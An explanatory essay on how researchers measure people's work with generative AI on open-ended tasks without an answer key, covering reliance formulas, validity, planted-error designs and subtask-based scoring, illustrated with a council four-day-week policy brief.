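# Measuring how well people work with generative AI on open-ended tasks that have no answer key

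## What is being measured when no answer key exists

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or code on request. People use it to write, plan, design and decide, and researchers want to know whether it helps them do these things better. In the usual experiment, researchers give participants a problem with a known answer, let some of them consult an AI, and count who gets it right. They call the known answer, which is fixed independently of the participants, the ground truth. This method works for closed-ended tasks, where researchers can mark an answer right or wrong or measure its distance from a known value. There is no obvious equivalent for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and which people usually work out over several rounds.

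Researchers use the terms differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, call a task open-ended whenever the answer has to be generated rather than picked from a list. By that definition, a long division problem is open-ended, although it has exactly one right answer. How a task can be scored depends on whether a right answer exists, whatever form the reply takes.

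Suppose a policy officer has an afternoon to draft a brief on whether the city should adopt a four-day week. The officer asks a chatbot for the main arguments, then for evidence from councils that have tried it, discards one paragraph, rewrites another, and after a dozen exchanges has two pages ending in a recommendation. Someone may well be writing this brief now. *Lambeth to review potential for four-day week trial* (Lepone, 2026) reported in October that the London borough would look into running a pilot. A researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot helped can easily time the work, but has no correct brief to compare the officer's with.

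### Four reasons for the missing key

The key is missing for four separate reasons, and each needs its own fix.

One reason a brief has no answer key is that many different briefs would be good. An officer might recommend adoption, a six-month pilot in two departments, or refusal on grounds of cost, and a competent reader could accept any of these. The assessment should therefore allow more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simple rating tasks. It compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with response set elicitation, where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. Someone who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can record that only under the second method. When the team compared five commercial language models as raters of toxic text, the model they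 selected using the usual single-label checks performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

A yes-or-no question has only three possible response sets, though, and a two-page brief has too many acceptable versions to list. For longer work, researchers have to describe what good answers have in common, typically in a rubric (a written list of criteria with a rating scale for each). An evaluator then has to apply the rubric. Carro and colleagues point out that an evaluation needs a human or AI evaluator wherever no formula defines quality and nobody has labelled the answers beforehand.

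Judges may also want different things. South Cambridgeshire District Council began a four-day week in 2023, with staff expected to do all their work in about 80% of their hours for full pay. According to the University of Salford's *Reports showcase four-day week performance* (2025), 21 of the 24 services monitored improved or held steady. Steve Reed, the minister responsible for local government, also drew on the independent report. His letter to the council, quoted in Lepone's *Council responds to four-day week fears* (2025), cites declines in rent collection, re-letting times and tenants' satisfaction with repairs. In the BBC's *Government criticises council's four-day week*, the council's leader, Bridget Smith, responds by citing savings of almost £400,000 a year and a 41% fall in staff turnover.

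Part of that quarrel is factual. The University of Salford adds that no service got worse after discounting variations caused by COVID, and an analyst could check whether that adjustment is fair. But Reed also holds that councils should not offer full-time pay for part-time work, and data on rent collection can't settle that. Suppose Smith gives a brief recommending adoption 9 out of 10 and Reed gives it 3. The average of 6 would represent neither rater's view, and more training wouldn't help, because neither has misread the brief. Researchers should decide in advance whose judgement the study is about, and publish the spread of scores along with any average. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish real differences in how raters interpret a task from lapses of attention and distortions introduced by forced choice. Researchers should try to remove the lapses and distortions while keeping the real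 differences.

Another measure is how well the work serves the user's own goals. Lambeth's administration hopes for less sickness, higher productivity and lower turnover, whereas South Cambridgeshire started its trial because it struggled to recruit and keep staff, so a brief that served one council could be of little use to the other. Individuals' goals differ too. One officer may need something passable by five o'clock, while another needs to understand the policy well enough to defend it before a committee. The researcher should therefore ask people before they begin what they are trying to achieve, and score the work against that.

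Unfortunately, people's goals can change as they work. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a kind of AI use in which person and system negotiate and revise the goals and scope of the work as they go. The researcher therefore has to ask about the officer's goals again afterwards, and may still be unable to tell whether the officer changed them after learning something or drifted towards whatever the chatbot wrote most fluently.

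Finally, the result may arrive only later. The South Cambridgeshire evaluation covered 27 months. A researcher can wait, or can use an early judgement if someone has shown that early judgements predict late results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this for research ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system, and each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers who did not know the source then scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.0 before they were carried out and 4.1 afterwards, while the human ideas scored 4.8 both times.

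That final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But it does show that early ratings overestimated the AI ideas far more than the human ones. Newer models have since overtaken the AI used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the warning about early ratings doesn't depend on the model being current.

Even waiting for the policy's results would not provide a reliable answer key for the brief, because those results are mainly evidence about the policy and only indirectly about the brief. A council can ignore sound advice, and a pilot can fail because of a hiring freeze that no officer could have foreseen.

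### Five kinds of outcome

A researcher must also decide what to measure. The output is the finished piece of work. An outcome is any result of the interaction, including effects on the officer and on other people. Studies of AI-assisted work measure at least five kinds of outcome, if the course of the session is counted as one.

| What a study measures | In the four-day-week example |
|---|---|
| The output | Does the brief report the evidence accurately, and does the evidence support the recommendation? |
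| The process | What did the officer ask for, check, rewrite, or accept untouched? |
| The user's experience | Did the work feel manageable, and did the officer feel in charge of it? |
| Lasting effects on the user | Next month, without the chatbot, does the officer write a better or worse brief than before? |
| Effects across many users | If fifty councils use the same chatbot, do their briefs converge on the same arguments? |

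A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the others. An officer might hand in an excellent brief and enjoy the work, but be unable to answer the committee's first question. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, think this matters most where no ground truth exists. Several replies may be reasonable there, and the central question becomes how the exchange affects the user's judgement. In one of their examples, which resembles the officer's case, a fluent, authoritative answer to an ambiguous managerial question may discourage the manager from seeking other views. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often that happens.

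In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose a three-part scheme for evaluating people and AI as teams. Task performance covers the quality and novelty of the result and the time it took. Human-centred outcomes include learning, mental effort, a sense of control and appropriate reliance, which means using AI advice when it helps and setting it aside when it does not. Collaborative fluency covers the working relationship, including turn-taking and recovery from misunderstandings. The scheme is more detailed than the table on everything that happens within a team.

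However, the scheme's unit is the team, so it has no natural place for effects across many users. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which AI use nudged groups of workers towards smaller, less diverse sets of ideas. Fifty briefs could each deserve a high mark but contain only three different arguments between them, and a researcher who grades them one at a time would miss this.

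### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Researchers can directly observe some outcomes, such as the minutes spent on a draft. Most of the interesting outcomes are constructs, which are qualities that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as writing quality or critical thinking. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea of construct validity to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same score.

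Scores can be highly reliable and still be nearly worthless as a measure of critical thinking. Suppose two raters score ten of these briefs for critical thinking, from 1 to 5, and give identical scores to nine and differ by one point on the tenth. That is closer agreement than most studies achieve. But suppose both raters were going by the number of citations. They gave a 5 to an officer who typed "add some references" and a 2 to another who spent an hour working out whether the COVID adjustment was justified and explained it in one plain paragraph.

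A little notation shows why more raters would not have helped. Write each score as

X = Q + B + E

where Q is the quality the study is after, B is an error that all the raters share about a given brief (here, the pull of the citations), and E is one rater's own slip. If the slips are independent, averaging over k raters divides the variance of E by k. It leaves B untouched. Close agreement is therefore evidence that E is small and no evidence at all about B. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, draws the same line between random and systematic error.

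Agreement between raters is only one form of reliability. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, lists others: stability over time, consistency across versions of an evaluation, and whether its components measure the same concept. The raters who count citations might meet all of these standards.

To catch them, a researcher needs evidence about validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. Content validity concerns whether a measure covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to score. Counting citations fails this test. Convergent evidence would come from agreement with a second measure of the same thing, such as a short oral examination of each officer. Discriminant evidence would show that scores do not track something irrelevant, such as length. A predictive check would compare the scores with how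 well the briefs later stood up to questions in committee.

None of these checks is decisive alone. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) explains that they must be used together because abstract concepts have no universally agreed scores against which to test a new measure. The paper recommends settling what a concept means before building the instrument that scores it. The two raters' employer might have had a good definition of critical thinking that the scoring sheet failed to capture, or might have had no written definition to check the sheet against.

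The second case is common in AI research. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on AI models. The review found that 21.7% gave no definition of what they claimed to measure, and that only 16.0% included any statistical testing of the benchmark's own properties. These benchmarks test models, so the percentages do not apply to studies of people at work.

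### The statement of the problem at CHI 2025

Tankelevitch and colleagues observe that people increasingly use AI for qualitative, open-ended work that "may lack ground truth" and takes several rounds, while many studies of cognition and of how people interact with AI have used simple closed-ended tasks because these are easier to control. The observation appears in section 4.3 of their synthesis of Tools for Thought, a workshop held in April 2025 at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. The workshop had 56 participants and 34 accepted papers and portfolios.

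Controlled conditions are useful because when everyone faces the same problem in the same way, a difference in scores has few possible causes. The standard formulas for reliance, the behaviour of using an AI's advice, can also only be applied when it is known whether the advice was right. The officer's afternoon of work has neither controlled conditions nor an answer key to check the advice against. By the third prompt, two officers with the same assignment are working on different drafts and reading different advice. The AI's performance can also depend on the course of the conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a test of 15 leading models whose performance fell by about 39% on average when the same instructions came over several turns instead of one.

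The synthesis gives two further reasons for new methods. Constructs such as critical thinking and agency are introspective, so self-reports depend on how well people understand their own minds. Changes in how people think or work may also take a long time to appear, so studies need to follow people over months or years.

The workshop identified these needs through a day's discussion and a set of submissions, but did not test any replacement. A sceptic could also object that schools have graded essays without an answer key for generations, and that psychologists already have questionnaires for mental effort and trust. Kulveit and colleagues accept that validated instruments exist, but say they need surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud, which is impractical for public leaderboards with hundreds of remote submissions. That is a fair answer for leaderboards but a weak one for a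 study of eighty policy officers, where a researcher could use all of these methods. The better case for new methods is that the person and the AI produce the work together. A teacher can usually treat an essay's grade as information about the pupil, but if a chatbot wrote half of an officer's brief, the grade doesn't show what the officer contributed.

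## How closed-ended experiments score people working with AI, and where the scoring fails

Closed-ended experiments separate what a person knew from what the AI added by having people answer each question twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system, in which the judge is the person taking the test and the advisor is another person or a machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, says it has become one of the most common designs in research on advice.

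### Answering twice

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used the design to study advice from a large language model. Each of 400 online workers answered two hard multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice that GPT-4o had produced beforehand, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right at either stage. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time. Scoring required no judgement, because the LSAT has an answer key and the researchers had counted the jars' contents.

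Participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right working alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have got 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it. They lost those 16 points by ignoring good advice and following bad advice. Copying the advice every time would have given them a slightly better score than 46.1%, since the advice was right half the time.

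Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that researchers should ask people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the AI helped someone reach a correct final answer, because the person may have already known it. Schemmer and colleagues also drop every case in which the first answer matches the advice, because reliance can't be observed there.

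### The formulas, on one set of numbers

Suppose a policy officer marks 50 statements about four-day-week trials as true or false, sees a chatbot's verdict on each, and then answers again. The results are:

| Officer's first answer | Chatbot's verdict | Statements | Officer's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Right on 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Right on 7 |
| Right | Right | 14 | Right on all 14 |
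| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Wrong on all 6 |

The two simplest measures ignore the truth altogether. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) uses both:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all answers = 35/50 = 0.70

Switch fraction = switches to the advice / cases of initial disagreement = 15/30 = 0.50

The officer changed sides in half of the disagreements. Whether that was wise depends on who was right, so Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements in two:

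Relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 12/20 = 0.60

Relative self-reliance = correct refusals / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 7/10 = 0.70

Low relative AI reliance means the officer ignores too much good advice (under-reliance). Low relative self-reliance means the officer follows too much bad advice (over-reliance). A perfect score is 1 on both, which Schemmer and colleagues think people will rarely if ever reach, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern people could learn to spot. Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This officer followed 60% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the officer followed good and bad advice at the same rate.

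The last measure, joint accuracy, is the share of final answers that are correct. Here it is 33/50, or 66%. The officer alone scored 24/50 (48%) and the chatbot alone 34/50 (68%). Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if

P(person with AI) > max(P(person), P(AI))

where P is performance. The officer gained 18 points from the chatbot and still fails this test, because copying every verdict would have earned 68%.

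In one experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. For half of them, the words that had influenced the AI were also highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without the highlighting and 38.87% with it, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.87% and 69.45%). Neither group was significantly more accurate after the advice than before it.

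Answers that are numbers allow a finer measure. Say the officer guesses that 40% of residents support a four-day week, the chatbot says 60%, and the officer settles on 55%:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the officer, so it is 0.75 here whether the advice made the estimate more accurate or less. If a later survey finds that support is 50%, the advice reduced the officer's error from 10 points to 5. If the survey finds 42%, the advice increased the error from 2 points to 13.

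The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first answer, because the denominator is then tiny. One of Bo and colleagues' participants guessed 600 beans, read advice of 544 and changed the answer to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped weights below −5 or above 5, while Logg and colleagues changed weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce different averages from the same answers.

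### Disagreements even with an answer key

Researchers have not agreed on how to score reliance, even where the right answer is known. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and 10 reported relative AI reliance. The review groups the definitions behind these measures into three "views".

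The differences are large enough to change a conclusion. For the officer's 50 statements, the traditional view puts over-reliance at 9 out of 16, or 56%, because it counts every final answer that follows wrong advice, including the six where officer and chatbot made the same mistake independently. Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view excludes those six, which leaves 3 bad switches out of 10, or 30%. The formula for over-reliance in the review's own appendix divides the same three by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%. The third view, "dominance", labels a correct switch to the AI's answer "beneficial over-reliance", although under the other two views it is what a sensible person should do.

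(The appendix also prints weight of advice upside down. Anyone who copies it will get 1.33 for the example above instead of 0.75.)

### The same formulas applied to a brief

Each formula has at least one term that cannot be calculated for the officer's afternoon with the chatbot. The officer started with a vague leaning towards adoption, received arguments on both sides, and ended by recommending a six-month pilot.

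| Measure | Term that becomes undefined |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice: the chatbot argued both sides, so it gave no single answer to match |
| Switch fraction | Cases of initial disagreement: the officer never committed to a first answer |
| Weight of advice | Initial, advice and final: nobody can subtract one draft from another |
| Relative AI reliance | Cases where the person was wrong and the AI right |
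| Relative self-reliance | Cases where the person was right and the AI wrong |
| Joint accuracy | Correct final answers |

Counting every defensible recommendation as correct would not fix the last three rows. If adoption, a pilot and refusal are all defensible, an officer who starts from any of them is never wrong, and neither is a chatbot that suggests any of them. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' denominators are then zero, and each measure becomes 0/0.

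Weight of advice can be partly applied to the officer's task. A researcher could get two of the three numbers it needs by asking the officer to rate support for a four-day week from 0 to 100 before and after the session. The third would have to be a rating from the chatbot, and its several pages of pros and cons don't include one. The researcher could ask the chatbot for a rating, but the officer wouldn't have seen it and so couldn't have been influenced by it. The result would also cover only the recommendation, and the officer spent most of the afternoon on the evidence.

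Joint accuracy carries over best to open-ended tasks, because the inequality works with any measure of performance, including rubric marks. But unlike an answer key, raters can be swayed by fluent prose, and if they all are, the comparison with unassisted officers overstates the benefit of AI.

### The assumptions behind the formulas

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why these measures break down for language models. Researchers developed most of them for systems that predict a label, such as "fake" or "genuine", and the few experiments on language models have mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements are true. The paper proposes new measures but does not test them. Its diagnosis is mostly persuasive and can be summarized as five assumptions that hold for the 50 statements but fail for the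 brief.

One is that people decide at a single moment. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis had people answer before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues defend this as a way to get online workers to engage with a puzzle they have no stake in, and compare it to a student who tries a problem before checking with ChatGPT. Some officers do write briefs that way. A researcher could make the rest do so by requiring a full draft before anyone opens the chatbot, but would then be studying how officers revise drafts, not how they write with a chatbot from the start. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* splits a task into three sub-tasks, each with its own decision. That helps when everyone follows the same steps, but officers writing briefs generally don't.

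The formulas also treat the person's contribution and the AI's as separate. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the advice was fixed in advance. A chatbot's reply depends on the prompt, so an officer who asks why four-day weeks fail will read different advice from one who asks how to make them work. Each may then agree with the advice partly because it reflects the opinion in their own question. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a model can influence how a user frames a problem as well as which suggestions the user takes. For example, a chatbot might arrange the arguments under recruitment, cost and service quality, and the officer might rewrite every sentence but keep the three headings. Edit distance, a count of the changes between two texts, would then suggest that the officer borrowed very little, even though the brief's main topics came from the chatbot.

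The scoring also assumes that people accept or reject advice whole. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between options A and B who finds the model's argument for A convincing but picks B anyway. The switch fraction counts this as rejecting the advice, though it is unclear whether the user relied on the model. The officer is constantly in this position, keeping a statistic but discarding the conclusion drawn from it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates agreement with the recommended decision from agreement with the reasoning behind it, and cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

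Partial acceptance of advice is hard to score even when the task is to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues found that participants relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement towards it counted as reliance, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely. A researcher can report all three figures for a numerical estimate, but a brief has no scale on which to set a threshold.

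The missing answer key is the most obvious problem, but it affects fewer of the measures than critics suggest. A researcher can count how often people side with an AI without knowing who is right, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that agreement and switch fraction presume a known ground truth. Logg and colleagues used weight of advice when participants predicted how attractive one person would find another. These measures need answers that a researcher can compare, but they need the truth only for judging whether the reliance was good or bad. That judgment is hard to make without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recasts reliance experiments more generally as decisions with payoffs, but in its example about predicting crime, the payoff still depends on whether the defendant was arrested again.

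*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) concludes that researchers should describe different patterns of AI use, which affect learning differently, instead of measuring how much people rely on AI and comparing that amount with the system's accuracy. That seems right for students' essays, but it is less satisfactory for the officer, whose brief may contain a false statistic that could do harm however the officer used the AI.

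The fifth assumption is that everyone has the same standard of success. Participants in a judge-advisor experiment are all trying to be right, and the bonus rewards them for it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people use the same model to look up facts, write creatively and get career advice, and that success means something different for each use. The standard can also vary within a single brief. Using the chatbot's wording unchanged suits the officer with a five o'clock deadline but not the one facing a committee, so the ideal amount of reliance differs even though the chatbot and the text are the same. Ibrahim and colleagues would therefore judge reliance partly by whether users later achieve what they set out to do.

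### What closed-ended experiments do better

None of this makes the older experiments useless, and in some respects nothing has replaced them.

The great advantage of closed-ended experiments is control. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some were told the figure came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Since the advice was identical and the labels were randomly assigned, the label is the only plausible explanation for the difference. Experimenters lose this control when they let participants chat freely with an AI, because the advice is no longer the same for everyone.

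The experiments are also cheap. Bo and colleagues' participants took a median of just under ten minutes and earned $1.28 plus an average bonus of seven cents. At that rate, paying 400 people costs about $540 before any platform fees, and there are no raters to train or pay. Writing about 400 policy briefs would take hundreds of working days, and raters would then have to read them.

Standard formulas make results easier to compare across laboratories. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses Schemmer and colleagues' two definitions in another experiment on fake reviews, so readers can compare the findings. Results are harder to compare when studies define over-reliance differently, but anyone can recompute the rates if researchers publish their raw counts.

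Most important, an answer key exposes harm that a favourable average can hide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But in trials where the AI was wrong, participants overrode its advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

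Schemmer and colleagues interpreted a rather similar result of their own less carefully. They argued that highlighting had not simply made people follow the AI more often, because relative self-reliance would then have dropped significantly. But a real drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance. A direct test of whether highlighting affected responses to good and bad advice differently would have been better evidence, and their design allows one. Neither analysis would be possible for the officer's brief, because nobody could sort the chatbot's suggestions into good and bad.

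The realistic tasks that critics want also include many closed-ended questions. For example, there is only one right answer to whether South Cambridgeshire's evaluation covered 27 months, or whether a cited report exists. Bad advice on these points does damage even when many different recommendations would be acceptable.

### Which findings might carry over

The exact numbers almost certainly don't carry over to other tasks. People gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 when guessing from one photograph, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. Experimenters also tend to make the advice wrong far more often than it would be in practice. Schemmer and colleagues' AI could classify 86% of reviews correctly, but they chose reviews so that it was right on only half, which gave them enough errors to study. Such frequent errors may also make participants more cautious, whereas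 an officer whose chatbot has been right all week has less reason to check.

Results can also depend considerably on the participants' expertise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Logg and colleagues compared labels on identical advice in three tasks, and lay participants favoured the algorithm in all of them. One task was about attraction, which suggests that the preference does not depend on having a hard factual question. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An officer with ten years in local government might behave like either group.

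Findings about the direction of an effect are more likely to transfer, particularly when the likely cause is present in both settings. If explanations make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right, a chatbot's answer, which is mostly explanation, may well have the same effect on a policy officer. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a result from Bo and colleagues is a reason for caution. They found that a disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice improved appropriate reliance on logic questions but not on questions about jars of beans, even though the same people answered both in the same ten minutes. If an effect doesn't transfer between those two tasks, it can't be assumed to transfer to writing a policy brief.

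Existing research on advice does little to bridge the gap. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues examined 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, one of laboratory experiments and one of observational research in organisations. The literature lacks studies that put the same people through both kinds of task.

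Such a study could have eighty officers judge the 50 statements and then, on another day, write a brief with a chatbot that makes some factual errors. The researcher would calculate each officer's relative self-reliance from the statements and count the false claims left in the brief. If the officers who resisted wrong verdicts also left fewer false claims in their briefs, the quick test would be a useful substitute for measuring at least that part of the work. If the two were unrelated, a high score on the quick test would not predict a more accurate brief. Half the officers could also see a disclaimer in both tasks, to check whether its effect on the statements carries over to the brief.

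Researchers can only test whether officers catch a chatbot's errors if it makes some, and a good chatbot may not make any. *Tailored to you* (2026) solved this by planting errors. People listing uses for a paperclip were given suggestions, ten of which were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread.

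## Building checkable parts into an open-ended task

By planting errors, a researcher can score an open-ended task without replacing it. The policy officer still writes a whole brief with a chatbot, and nobody has to say what the best brief would be. The researcher knows that certain statements on the officer's screen are false and can count how many remain in the finished brief. Researchers can also divide the work into subtasks, some of which have right answers, or let people chat freely with an AI about a question that has a right answer. With any of these methods, the main difficulty is justifying conclusions about the rest of the work from the part that was scored.

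### Planting errors

The researcher first picks facts the officer will probably need, such as the length of the South Cambridgeshire trial, and writes a false version of each. The simplest way to have the chatbot deliver them is to give everyone the same prepared draft. In a live conversation, a program can swap the false version into the reply before it appears. Afterwards the researcher checks which false claims the officer saw and which of those reached the finished brief. If the officer never prompted the reply that would have contained a false claim, that claim doesn't count as missed.

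The catch rate is misleading by itself, because an officer who deletes half the draft will remove a lot of errors. The researcher should therefore also count the true claims that people strike out. Suppose a draft contains 10 false claims and 40 true ones. Officer A removes 8 of the false claims and 4 of the true ones, while officer B removes 8 false and 20 true. Both catch 80% of the errors, but their false-alarm rates are 10% and 50%. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, combines the two rates:

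d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Officer A scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and officer B scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0.

Even when an officer removes an error, they may have cut the paragraph for length without noticing it. Asking the officer about a few deletions after the session would help establish why they made them.

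A bigger worry is that planted errors may differ from natural ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. They point out that a model's fabrications are worded as confidently as its facts. Someone who rejects the suggestion to slice bread with a paperclip, which was planted in the experiment described earlier, could still fail to notice that a plausible citation is fake. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting real mistakes collected from earlier sessions with the same chatbot.

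Planted errors can also put people on guard. One obvious blunder in the first reply may make the officer check everything that follows. The researcher can plant fewer errors, but with two per person the only possible catch rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, so the study needs many more people. Comparing catch rates before and after each person's first catch would give some idea of how much their vigilance rose. (The researcher should also tell participants about the errors at the end, or some of them will go on believing that the trial lasted nine months.)

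People catch some kinds of errors far more often than others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to evaluate and improve a flawed analysis plan and a flawed data notebook without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted the software being studied. Nobody noticed that the notebook listed correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, followed by an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. Catching this required comparing the text with the numbers. Changing the mix of errors could produce almost any average catch rate, so it is better to report the rate for each type separately.

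These participants also knew that their job was to find errors, so their scores reflect how well they could do so when asked. The officer with a five o'clock deadline may not look for errors at all. Ma and colleagues say they can't validate the two exercises as stand-ins for how people work with an AI.

### Using a mistake the AI makes anyway

The main task in the same study avoided the problem of artificial errors. Ma and colleagues chose a take-home assessment that a major US software company had used to hire data scientists. The participants, five each from design, product management, software engineering and data science, had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. They thought aloud while working with an AI agent, a system that writes and runs code itself.

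The dataset doesn't record who left, as the instructions state, so participants had to construct a substitute. In pilots, an agent given the instructions in one prompt would build the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings a likely leaver, and then "predict" leaving from hours and meetings. This mistake, which data scientists call label leakage, produces a meaningless accuracy of around 90% or more.

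Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model. Eleven of the 15 models had label leakage, and none of those 11 people noticed. Nobody planted the mistake, but a grader who knows what to look for can mark it as present or absent. Using unplanted mistakes this way seems worth doing more widely. A better AI model might not make the same mistake, though, so researchers would have to repeat the pilot whenever they changed AI models.

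The study also suggests that people who finish more of a task can understand it less. Two researchers rated how much of the work each participant kept or handed over. Participants who kept more of the work finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understood it better (0.73). Understanding was judged from their answers to questions such as whether the data recorded who had left. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding.

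Ma and colleagues add in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who left the building of the model to the agent averaged 52% for validity, against 62% for those who steered it themselves, and Ma and colleagues report in the main text that delegation and validity were not significantly correlated. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because a notebook without a trained model can't have label leakage. Graders marked that item as not applicable, so people who stopped early could not lose marks on it. The time limit may matter too, since job applicants had several days for the same assessment. The study included 20 people from one company, and Ma and colleagues present all of this as a source of hypotheses.

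### Dividing the work into subtasks

Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer task in *Precision Proactivity* (first released as *Evaluations at Work*). They paid 34 finance and accounting freelancers to value a fictional tyre manufacturer that was considering a merger. Participants had up to ten hours and could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.

The lead author, who had worked in finance, drafted a list of everything a valuation involves, and 93 practitioners with an average of almost 11 years' experience suggested corrections. The final list has 116 subtasks in six phases: collecting data, analysing the company's finances, analysing the industry, building valuation models, reconciling their results and drafting the report. The researchers then labelled each passage in 2,183 pages of chat transcripts with the subtasks it concerned. Seven experienced graders scored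 the finished reports subtask by subtask.

Rating each part of the work separately shows where the AI may have helped, which one overall grade can't do. When a subtask came up in a participant's chat, the odds of a higher quality rating for that part of the report were 1.66 times as great. But participants chose what to ask about, so the higher ratings may come from extra effort on those parts rather than from the AI's help.

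The framework also treats the list as a map and measures distances on it. "Structural coherence" is the average distance between the subtasks mentioned in one message:

C = sum of the distances between all pairs of subtasks / number of pairs

If a reply mentions three subtasks, and the distances between each pair are 2, 4 and 6 steps, C is 4. Despite the name, a higher number means a less coherent message. A related measure, diversity, applies the same calculation to a prompt and its reply together, to show whether the reply is off topic.

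The "information frontier" is meant to capture the subtasks the user has some working knowledge of. Each message carries one unit of attention, split equally among the subtasks it mentions, and a subtask joins the frontier once it has accumulated 0.25 units. A subtask therefore joins immediately if the message mentions four or fewer, but in a message that mentions five, each gets only 0.2 units and must be mentioned again to join. The threshold is based on research suggesting that people can hold about four items in short-term memory. Each additional step between a subtask and the frontier was associated with about 23% lower odds of a higher quality rating.

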